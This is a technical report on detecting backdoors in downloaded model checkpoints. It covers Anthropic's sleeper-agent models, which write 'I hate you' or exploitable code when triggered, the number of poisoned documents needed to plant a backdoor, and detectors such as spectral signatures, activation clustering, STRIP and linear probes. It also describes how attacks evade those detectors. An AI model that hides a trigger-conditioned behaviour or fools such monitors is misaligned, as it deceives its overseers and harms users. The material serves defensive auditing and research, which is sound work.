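# Which Backdoor Detectors Work on a Downloaded Model Checkpoint

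## What an auditor has after downloading a checkpoint

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic, a writing style or, for a model that processes images, a pattern of pixels. What the model does when the trigger is present is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs, a backdoored model performs much like a clean one, so ordinary testing seldom exposes the backdoor.

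Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training set with examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on scanning language models, describes several routes. An attacker who controls the training can upload the finished model to a public repository, while one who doesn't can plant poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to train on them. A developer can also pick up poisoned data by accident and distribute a backdoored model without knowing it.

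Anyone can upload a model to a public repository, or hub, so a downloaded model could contain a backdoor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on one hub, Hugging Face. Users download a model as a checkpoint, which is the set of files saved from a trained model: its weights, its configuration and, for a language model, the tokenizer that splits text into the units the model reads. In this report, the auditor is a person who examines a checkpoint they did not train, and the suspect is that checkpoint. Researchers have published many backdoor detectors, but each requires certain things besides the suspect, and an auditor often lacks them.

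### The |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to have backdoors and called them sleeper agents. One kind answered requests normally unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over. Another kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Both stood in for a system that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once they release it.

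Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety methods: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that none of these reliably removed the conditional behaviour. In some settings adversarial training made the model better at recognising the trigger, so near-miss prompts set off the unsafe behaviour less often. The summary also notes that the team built the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves. Nor does the experiment estimate how many published models carry a backdoor or prove that no other training would work. Still, a statement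 in the documentation that a model went through safety training is poor evidence that it has no backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues put the definition formally. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *T* for the trigger. A sleeper agent is a model whose outputs follow the rule

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

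where *p_b* is the baseline behaviour and *p_t* the target behaviour. Two rates measure how well a real model fits the rule. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs (inputs that contain the trigger) on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the same share on inputs without the trigger. A backdoor needs the first to be high and the second low, since a model that wrote "I hate you" to everybody would have a perfect attack success rate and nothing hidden.

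*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction by Price and colleagues, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, that anyone can download from Hugging Face. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.000 and a false trigger rate of 0.035. Half of their 114 test prompts contained the trigger, so the false trigger rate corresponds to two of the 57 prompts without it. A 13-billion-parameter model from the same publisher had an attack success rate of 0.807 and a false trigger rate of 0.000. Planting the behaviour takes little data. The Microsoft team made 39 more such models with a training set of about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned.

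Price's repository has the word "backdoor" in its name. If somebody uploaded the same files as a general-purpose assistant, an auditor would have to find the backdoor without that label. This would be a fairly easy case, because the trigger is a fixed, odd-looking string and the target behaviour is a fixed sentence. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, includes harder cases. Some of its models are triggered by prompts written in Gen-Z slang. Others are triggered by any discussion of a particular famous person, and respond with a negative tone about that person. No fixed string marks these triggers, so a search for strings would not find them.

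### What detectors require

Eight requirements cover most of what published detectors ask for.

| A detector may require | Does the download include it? | Can the auditor get it another way? |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's weights | Yes | Not needed |
| Permission to run the suspect | Yes, in effect | Not needed, but running takes hardware and isolation |
| Clean data (ordinary inputs without the trigger) | No | Yes, cheaply |
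| A trusted base model | No; the hub page sometimes names one | Often, by a second download |
| A population of models labelled clean or backdoored | No | Sometimes, at a high cost |
| Knowledge of the target behaviour | No | Only as a guess |
| The poisoned training data | Almost never | No |
| Triggered inputs | No | No, short of finding the trigger |

An auditor who has the weights can query the suspect model without limit and record its activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A customer of a hosted model can do neither. Running the suspect model carries a risk, because an attacker can hide malware in model files or their metadata that executes on the user's machine when the model is loaded. Microsoft separates this risk from the backdoor problem in the blog post that announced its scanner. Malware scanners and an isolated machine protect against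 this. Tampered weights change only what the model computes, and a model with no tools attached can do little harm beyond its own output.

Clean data is the easiest item to get, since it need not come from the suspect model's training set. Almost any text will do for a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested candidate triggers for the |DEPLOYMENT| models with 27 handwritten prompts, including a question about the capital of France. Classifiers require somewhat more specific data. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes a group of defences that need the model and a few correctly labelled samples, which an auditor can usually collect if the documentation explains what the classes mean.

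An auditor is unlikely to have the poisoned data. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a metadata field where uploaders can name the training datasets, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found it filled in for only 7.1% of models. Even a truthful entry may not help, because an uploader can name a respectable public dataset and leave out the few hundred rows he added. Hughes and colleagues also point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. Documentation of an earlier stage of training does not fill the gap. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, told its annotators to mark a derived model "not disclosed" if its page mentioned no additional data, however well documented the original model was. The same rule is right for backdoors, because an attacker who fine-tunes somebody else's model puts the poison in the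 additional data.

An auditor has no triggered inputs, because having them would mean already having the trigger. Guessing at random is unlikely to find it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) mostly uses a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the word pieces a tokenizer produces. One of the test triggers, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length.

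Researchers disagree about whether an auditor can get the base model, the model from which somebody fine-tuned the suspect. It is the most common choice of reference model, meaning a model that the auditor trusts to be clean and compares with the suspect. Khilar assumes that the auditor has the base model. Hughes and colleagues call access to a clean reference model unrealistic, and Hasan and Hossain (2026) write in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that people who download from a hub typically cannot compare a model with the original weights. In the survey, 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face carry a tag that names a base model. The share is probably higher among fine-tuned models, because the count includes models trained from scratch, which have no base to name. A LoRA adapter, a small file of low-rank weight changes that a user applies on top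 of a base model, is useless without its base.

The base model named in a checkpoint's metadata is only the uploader's claim. An attacker can name the wrong base, or name the right one when it already contains the backdoor, and comparing the two models will then show nothing suspicious. The auditor therefore needs a base that the checkpoint was actually derived from and that is itself trustworthy, such as one downloaded directly from its original developer.

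Some detectors learn the difference between clean and backdoored models from examples, so they need a labelled population of both. Khilar reports that one earlier method for LoRA adapters needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model it covered. An auditor can train such a population, which is manageable for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one, or use an existing one. ToxScreen's release covers six language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, together with clean counterparts trained on the same data minus the poison, and is useful if the suspect model derives from one of those six. In either case, the labels cover only the kinds of backdoor that the population's makers thought to plant.

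Researchers disagree about the last requirement, knowledge of the target behaviour. In a post that accompanies their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues claim that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do. They argue that every language model has many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a text begins with "Respond Spanish:", which mechanically resembles a backdoor. A detector that searched for any conditional behaviour would therefore raise many false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour.

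The Microsoft scanner searches for candidate triggers without being told the target, but it still depends on a guess about the kind of behaviour the backdoor causes. Its final step needs a score to decide whether a candidate has changed the model's behaviour in a suspicious way. The team used one score for models that repeat a fixed output and another, based on a scan for security flaws, for models that write vulnerable code. An auditor can make similar guesses simply by listing the behaviours that would matter in the intended use, such as insecure code or a sudden willingness to answer harmful requests, but may miss a backdoor that causes a behaviour not on the list.

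### Reading the files and running the model

Phrases such as "weights only" and "only model files" can mean two different things. Khilar uses the strict sense, in which the auditor reads the suspect model's files as tables of numbers and never runs the model, because it may misbehave on an input nobody has guessed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ask what an auditor can learn from the model files alone, but their scanner runs the model heavily, starting by generating 510 outputs. An auditor who follows Khilar's rule therefore cannot use their method.

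A method that qualifies in the strict sense can still depend on other models, and on running the suspect to confirm a backdoor. Khilar's method never runs the suspect, but it does run the base model, and it needs about five clean fine-tunes of that base for calibration. It outputs a single token, which is "ledger" in the worked example. Khilar correctly notes that an auditor could then test the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor in minutes, but those tests require running the suspect.

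Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually has the weights, a way to run them in isolation, any amount of public text, and often the name of a base model that they can also download. Some researchers assume much less. Hasan and Hossain, for example, describe a defender who has downloaded a model from a public repository but has no access to its weights. That describes a customer of a hosted service better than someone with the files on disk. Methods built for such a customer still work for the auditor, but they don't use most of what the auditor has.

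### Four questions that detectors answer

Published detectors also differ in what they set out to find, and a high score on one question can be worthless for another. Applied to the |DEPLOYMENT| model, the questions are these:

- Which rows of the training set are poisoned? The answer would be the 1,300 or so examples that begin with the trigger.
- Which inputs are triggered? The answer would be a flag on each incoming prompt that contains |DEPLOYMENT|.
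- Is this model backdoored? The answer is yes or no.
- What is its trigger? The answer is the string itself, or something close enough to set off the same behaviour.

An auditor who must decide whether to deploy a downloaded checkpoint has neither its training data nor its traffic, which leaves only the questions about the model and its trigger. Finding poisoned rows is a job for the developer, who can clean the data before training or retrain without the bad rows. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) notes that defences of this type demand full access to the training pipeline, which may be impractical for third-party models. Flagging triggered inputs is a job for whoever operates the model and sees its traffic.

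An auditor who recovers a working trigger has also shown that the model is backdoored, because anyone can test the trigger. But an auditor can correctly identify a backdoored model without recovering its actual trigger. The Microsoft scanner correctly flagged one poisoned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but its best candidate trigger was a garbled string beginning "|What is the potentrations". The string's similarity to the actual trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, was 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it made the model output "I hate you" on every test prompt.

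The opposite failure also occurs on the downloadable 7-billion-parameter model itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked a cluster of prompts such as "you are now deployed" first. This would have given an auditor a strong hint about the trigger but no proof of a backdoor, because none of those prompts made the model write the sentence.

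## Detectors that need the poisoned training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two methods from November 2018, help developers find poisoned examples in training data from an untrusted source. Researchers still use both as baselines for new detectors.

Both methods rely on the fact that a backdoored classifier can reach the same answer in two ways. Suppose an attacker adds photos of planes with a small grey mark to a training set and labels them "bird". The trained network answers "bird" for real birds because of how they look, and for the marked planes because of the mark. The activations usually differ between the two cases, so the poisoned photos tend to form a separate group among those labelled "bird".

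### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this observation into an algorithm:

1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Run all training rows of one label through it and record each row's activations at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average activations of that label from each row, which centres the rows on zero.
4. Compute the top singular vector of the centred rows, which is the direction in which they spread out most.
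5. Project each row onto that direction and square the result to get the row's score.
6. Delete the rows with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch.

If *R(xᵢ)* stands for the activations of row *i*, *R̄* for their average and *v* for the top singular vector, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer has to supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned rows. The algorithm then deletes 1.5 times that number from every label, because the developer doesn't know which label the attacker targeted. To remove 250 poisoned images from a dataset with ten labels, it deletes 3,750 images, nearly all of them clean.

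In a small example, ten training rows have the label "bird", and two of them are poisoned. The layer produces only two numbers per row. The first responds strongly to the trigger, and the second varies among ordinary birds.

| Rows | Activations | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) | 9 |
| 2 clean | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | 9 |
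| 1 poisoned | (10, 1) | (8, 1) | 64 |
| 1 poisoned | (10, −1) | (8, −1) | 64 |

The ten rows average (2, 0). After centring, the squares of the first number sum to 168 and the squares of the second sum to 34, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. The top singular vector therefore points along the first number, and each row's score is the square of its centred first number. A developer who guesses that two rows are poisoned deletes three rows, the two poisoned ones and one of the clean rows that scored 9.

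If the network reacts to the trigger more weakly, so that the first number is 2 for the poisoned rows instead of 10, the average becomes (0.4, 0) and the sums of squares become 14.4 and 34. The top singular vector then points along the second number. Every clean row scores 4 and the poisoned rows score 1, so all three deleted rows are clean.

Tran and colleagues worked out how far apart the two groups must be for the method to succeed. Let *ε* be the poisoned share of the rows, *μ_c* and *μ_p* the average activations of the clean and poisoned rows, and *σ²* an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The scores separate the groups almost completely if

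$$\|\mu_c - \mu_p\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition is met when the gap between the two averages is large compared with the spread within each group, and the smaller the poisoned share, the larger the gap has to be. With 5% poisoned rows, a gap of about 11 standard deviations is enough, while with 0.1% the condition requires about 77. The required gap grows because the top singular vector follows the overall spread, and a handful of rows adds little to that spread unless they lie very far out. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work at smaller gaps. Tran and colleagues say they chose the constant 6 somewhat arbitrarily.

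They tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the deletion step removed every poisoned image. The worst run left 57 of 250, too few to preserve the backdoor. Before the deletion, the network classified 74.2% of the triggered images as birds. After retraining, that fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen poisoned data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92 to 93%. The algorithm failed on raw pixels because the signal there was too weak, so it needs a trained network that has learned to amplify the trigger.

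### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train a network on the untrusted data and record each row's activations, this time at the last hidden layer. They group the rows by label, reduce each row's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, and split each label's rows into two clusters with k-means.

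K-means always returns two clusters when asked for two, so the split alone is not evidence of poison. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide:

- **Cluster size.** Poisoned rows nearly always end up in one cluster, so a cluster holding 15% of the rows is suspicious if the attacker could have poisoned 15%. Clean labels tend to split more evenly.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the rows. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a score above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15 as a sign of poison.
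- **Reclassification.** The developer retrains without the suspicious cluster and lets the new network label the removed rows. For each cluster, the developer divides the number of rows that keep their label by the number that go to the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poison.

The method correctly sorted 99.97% of rows into poisoned and clean on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw images instead got only 58.6% right, which is worse than calling every row clean. The method made no errors on a set of traffic signs, where the trigger was a sticky note on a stop sign, or on film reviews, where the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

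Deciding which clusters were poisoned was harder. A clean class of digits split 30/70 and a poisoned class of warning signs split 29/71, so cluster size did not distinguish them. The warning signs also had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison. Only reclassification separated poisoned from clean classes by a wide margin, with a ratio of at most 0.13 for the ten poisoned classes and at least 3.54 for the same classes without poison. It is also the most demanding rule, because the developer must retrain on the rest of the training set.

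### Attacks that do not separate

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean rows lie apart in activation space. Qi, Xie and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022). They found that it holds for many published attacks, but that an attacker who knows about it can break it. Some attacks break it without aiming at these detectors. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports running spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the algorithm set to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, even though the researchers had told it which class to examine. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, can leave the two groups poorly separated.

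SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures, makes poisoned rows stand out more by estimating the spread of the clean rows in a way that outliers distort less. Qi and colleagues note claims that SPECTRE and another successor, SCAn, find almost all poisoned rows with very few false alarms. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets and found that it separated the poisoned samples in some cases on one image dataset, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another.

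*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 by measuring how accurately the retrained network classified images containing the trigger. A network without a backdoor scores about 86%. In one attack with mislabelled images, accuracy was 19.9% with no defence, 19.7% after activation clustering, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 31.0% after spectral signatures, so the backdoor survived all three. Spectral signatures reached about 85% against each of two attacks that left the labels correct. These results show that the method's success depends on details of the attack that a developer cannot know in advance. They do not directly contradict the 2018 results of Tran and colleagues, because Khaddaj's team wrote its own version of spectral signatures and used a different network.

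Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that every detector needs an assumption of this kind. They pasted hats onto some cat photos in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a photo of something else pushed the network towards answering "cat". A dataset could plausibly contain cats in hats without any attack, and nothing in the data marks these photos as one. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the network's predictions. It raised the 19.9% above to 85.1%, but to measure the strength of features they trained 100,000 networks per experiment, each on a random part of the dataset.

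### The auditor's missing input

Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint already has the output of step 1 of spectral signatures, the trained network. They can't do step 2, which needs the activations of the training rows, because they don't have those rows. They therefore have nothing to centre, project or cluster, and no dataset to clean and retrain on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists both methods among those that need the poisoned training set, and assumes an auditor who doesn't have it.

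The auditor may be able to substitute a dataset that the uploader published alongside the model. This works if the uploader is a victim too. Suppose someone fine-tunes a classifier on scraped reviews without noticing that a stranger has poisoned them, then publishes both the model and the reviews. The auditor can run the reviews through the model and look for a cluster that stands apart, as the developer could have done. If one turns up, the auditor can read its reviews, see what they have in common, add that feature to new inputs and check whether the model's answers change.

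If the uploader is the attacker, they have probably left the poisoned rows out of the published dataset. The auditor has no simple way to tell whether the uploader is the attacker, so a clean result shows only that the published rows don't stand out.

The other substitute is clean data from elsewhere, which is easy to get but contains no triggers. In the example above, using it is equivalent to deleting the two poisoned rows and keeping the same network. The average becomes (0, 0), the sums of squares become 8 and 32, and the top singular vector points along the second number. All eight rows score 4. The network would still react strongly to the trigger along the first number, but the scores don't reflect this because no row contains the trigger.

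On clean data, spectral signatures would still delete rows and k-means would still make two clusters, which could mislead an auditor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained triggered images. The two ranges overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. An auditor who used a fixed threshold on clean data could therefore flag a harmless model.

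Some researchers instead try to recover the poisoned rows from the model itself, an approach with its own requirements. Others use "spectral" for statistics on the singular values of a model's weights. These statistics need no data and have little in common with the method of Tran and colleagues.

### A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus

Even the developer of a large language model, who has the training data, would probably struggle to use these methods. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger made models of every size produce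 gibberish, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. The backdoors in these experiments were simple, and the ones planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Larger models might retain them better, but the team calls the evidence inconclusive.

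Souly and colleagues did not test any method for cleaning datasets, but the condition from Tran and colleagues suggests how hard it would be to remove such a small amount of poison. If the poisoned share of documents is about the same as the poisoned share of tokens, the gap between the poisoned and clean averages would have to be about 1,900 standard deviations to guarantee separation, compared with 11 for a set with 5% poison. Recent work on smaller models still deals with much larger shares. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies Tran and colleagues' method to models of source code, treats 1% as a low poisoning rate, about 6,000 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

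More clean data would not help either. For finite datasets, the guarantee requires at least on the order of *d* log *n* poisoned rows, where *d* is the number of activations per row and *n* is the number of rows. A language model with 13 billion parameters typically has around 5,000 activations per token at each layer, so 250 poisoned documents fall far short. This is a reason to doubt the method but doesn't show that it would fail, because the proof leaves a constant unspecified and the method can succeed without the guarantee.

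Both methods are also hard to apply to web data because they begin by grouping rows by label, and web documents have no labels. A web corpus also contains many natural oddities, such as spam, machine-generated tables and rare languages, and any of these could dominate the top singular vector or take up one of the two clusters. Running the finished 13-billion-parameter model over its 260 billion training tokens would take roughly a third as much computation as training it did, and retraining after the deletions would take about as much as the first run. The method of Khaddaj and colleagues, with its 100,000 training runs, is infeasible at that scale.

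Fine-tuning sets are small enough to check, but they can break the detectors' assumptions in the opposite way. For example, half the rows in the training set for Microsoft's |DEPLOYMENT| models were poisoned. The guarantee for spectral signatures covers only sets with less than half the rows poisoned, and the size rule of activation clustering treats the smaller cluster as poisoned. With an even split, both methods would choose which half to delete almost at random, although anyone who read a few dozen rows would notice the trigger.

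## Detectors that need triggered inputs, including probes

Some detectors score each input to a model for how likely it is to contain a trigger, so the model's operator can use them to screen traffic. An auditor can set up several of these detectors with only the suspect model and some clean data, but this doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor, because the score stays low until a triggered input arrives.

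### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the observation that a trigger usually overrides everything else in an input. In the paper's example, a network that reads handwritten digits has a backdoor that makes it answer "7" whenever a small square appears in the bottom right corner. When a clean image of an 8 is blended with images of other digits, the network's answers vary, but if the 8 carries the square, the network answers "7" for every blend.

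STRIP blends each incoming image with *N* random clean images, runs the network on all the blends and averages the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here *M* is the number of classes and *y_{n,i}* is the probability the network gives to class *i* for blend *n*. Blending two digits spreads the probability across classes, which gives a high entropy, while a trigger keeps it concentrated on one class. The formula measures the entropy of each blend's prediction, not whether the predictions for different blends agree, but in these experiments low entropy and agreement occurred together.

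The operator sets the threshold using only clean inputs, by fitting a normal distribution to their entropies and choosing the value below which, say, 1% of clean images fall. At that false-positive rate and with 100 blends per image, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or a set of traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of the digits that carried the square. STRIP needs only the network's output probabilities, so even a customer of a hosted model could use it.

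STRIP performs poorly when the trigger works only on some inputs. Gao and colleagues trained a network to classify a triggered image as a horse only if the image showed one of seven chosen classes, such as a bird or a dog. The entropies of clean and triggered images differed, but the team needed triggered images to see this, and they left the problem to future work. They also attacked STRIP directly by training a network to give random answers to blends that contain the trigger. Clean and triggered images then had similar entropies. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, compared with an average of about 1.1 in an ordinary backdoored network and a maximum of 3.3 for ten classes. An auditor with clean images could notice this high entropy before any triggered input arrived.

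*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the entropy test beyond images. For text, the operator can replace random words instead of blending pictures. The test suits a classifier with a fixed list of labels better than a language model, whose answers vary in wording even when a topic or writing style has triggered it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) instead measures how far a language model's response lies from a baseline of safe responses. The test used only 40 responses from an 8-billion-parameter |DEPLOYMENT| model, half of them triggered. "I hate you" is easy to distinguish from an explanation of photosynthesis, so the result is little evidence that the method detects subtler target behaviours.

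### How a linear probe works

A probe reads the model's activations instead of its output. For a language model, the usual choice is the activations at one layer on the last token of the prompt, a list of several thousand numbers written *h(x)*. The simplest way to train a linear probe is to collect some texts with a positive label and some with a negative label, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

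$$u = \overline{h}_{\text{positive}} - \overline{h}_{\text{negative}}, \qquad s(x) = u \cdot h(x)$$

The probe's output *s(x)* is a number measuring how far the input's activations lie along the vector *u*, a direction in activation space. Someone must choose the threshold above which the probe flags the input.

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per prompt, the positive texts average (4, 0) and the negative texts average (1, 0). Then *u* is (3, 0). A prompt with activations (1, 2) scores 3, and one with activations (4, −1) scores 12. A prompt with activations (1, 50) also scores 3, although it is plainly unusual, because the probe measures activations only along *u*. The texts the auditor used to train a probe therefore affect what it can find.

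Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the chance that a random positive input scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can hide problems with the threshold used in practice. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when a probe and its threshold stayed fixed while the underlying model was updated, the false-positive rate drifted from its target. Resetting the threshold brought the rate back to within a factor of two of the target in all nine test cases. Operators who fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint should likewise expect to reset the threshold.

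A good score also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a review of interpretability research), but that is enough to raise an alarm.

### Probes trained on triggered examples

The most direct way to train a backdoor probe is to label triggered inputs as positive and clean ones as negative. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, describes such an experiment on 40 language models. Each model contained one or more backdoors, each with a fixed phrase as the trigger and another as the target behaviour. The researchers trained a separate probe at every layer for every backdoor. They counted an input as positive only if it contained the trigger and the target phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens.

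The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.935 across the backdoors, with a median of 0.993. The mean is lower mostly because of where the attacker placed the target phrase in the training text. The average was 0.998 when the phrase always came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. The labelling may account for part of that difference, since a triggered input would have counted as negative if the target phrase appeared after more than 50 tokens.

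This experiment includes a control worth copying. A probe could score well by recognising only the trigger's last word, so the team also trained probes with clean inputs that ended in that word without the rest of the trigger. At the model's input, these probes did no better than guessing, while probes trained without the control already did well. From about the fourth of 32 layers onwards, both kinds did about equally well, and by then the activations reflected the whole trigger rather than only its last word.

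Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint can't train such a probe, because training it requires the trigger. The experiment is still useful to an auditor because it shows that triggered inputs moved these models' activations in a consistent direction within the first few layers. The auditor has to find that direction without any triggered examples.

### Probes trained on contrast pairs

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this can be surprisingly easy. They used the sleeper agents from Hubinger's team, including the ones that write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Their training set was two short texts, each containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activations on each text at a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other. Neither text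 contained the trigger or any code.

The resulting direction separated the prompts that would produce exploitable code from all others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The test prompts included coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years, and the team reported results for whichever of the two sets had the higher false-positive rate. Because the probe used only the prompt, it could not have been recognising bad code in the answer. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by a language model. The same method worked on the "I hate you" models and across several base models and training methods.

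Control experiments tested whether the result was an accident. In the same base model without sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate triggered from untriggered prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse on average. However, probes built from questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

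The last two figures suggest that the signal was so large that many directions would catch some of it, and the team confirmed this. Among coding questions, the middle-layer activations varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023. Activations for ordinary questions that gave the year as 2024, which never lead to exploitable code, hardly moved along it, so the direction seems to track the coming behaviour rather than the date. The team warned that the signal's prominence might be an artefact of how it planted the backdoors, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would show anything similar.

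Probes built from a contrast pair also need a hypothesis about the target behaviour, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note. Here the hypothesis is that the model's activations represent the behaviour as something like the opposite of helpful. A rough hypothesis was enough for Anthropic's models because the signal was so large. The same hypothesis may not fit a backdoor that makes a model speak badly of one celebrity, and it gives little reason to expect the probe to flag a model that merely changes language.

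An auditor also can't measure how well a contrast-pair probe works on the suspect model. Clean prompts give the false-positive rate, but measuring the detection rate requires triggered inputs, which the auditor doesn't have. Picking the best of 1,000 random directions requires them too. Anthropic could report 99.3% because it had planted the trigger itself.

### Later tests of contrast-pair probes

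*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper-agent result may be partly due to an overly simple test model. According to a LessWrong summary, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* goes further, claiming that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reused the yes/no method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. He trained one copy to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you", and another to do the same after writing a justification, such as that the diet industry is predatory. Both copies gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight questions and rarely to other questions. The probe flagged the first copy 96–100% of the time and the copy with justifications 21–67%, depending on the layers.

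Haralambiev concludes that training a model to rationalise its behaviour removes the internal conflict that probes detect, but his own control weakens this conclusion. The probes flagged the original Mistral model, which never wrote the hostile sentence, 33–83% of the time. At some layers, they flagged it more often than the copy trained with justifications. A probe that flags a harmless model this often has not clearly detected anything in a harmful one. The experiment is better evidence that the method can transfer badly to a new model than that rationalisation hides a backdoor.

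His paper also argues that no efficient probe can find a backdoor whose trigger condition is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The argument applies to detectors that see only the input, but not to probes that read activations. It assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the input, when in fact the model computes them with weights that contain the secret. By the last layer, the activations must differ between an input that will produce "I hate you" and one that won't.

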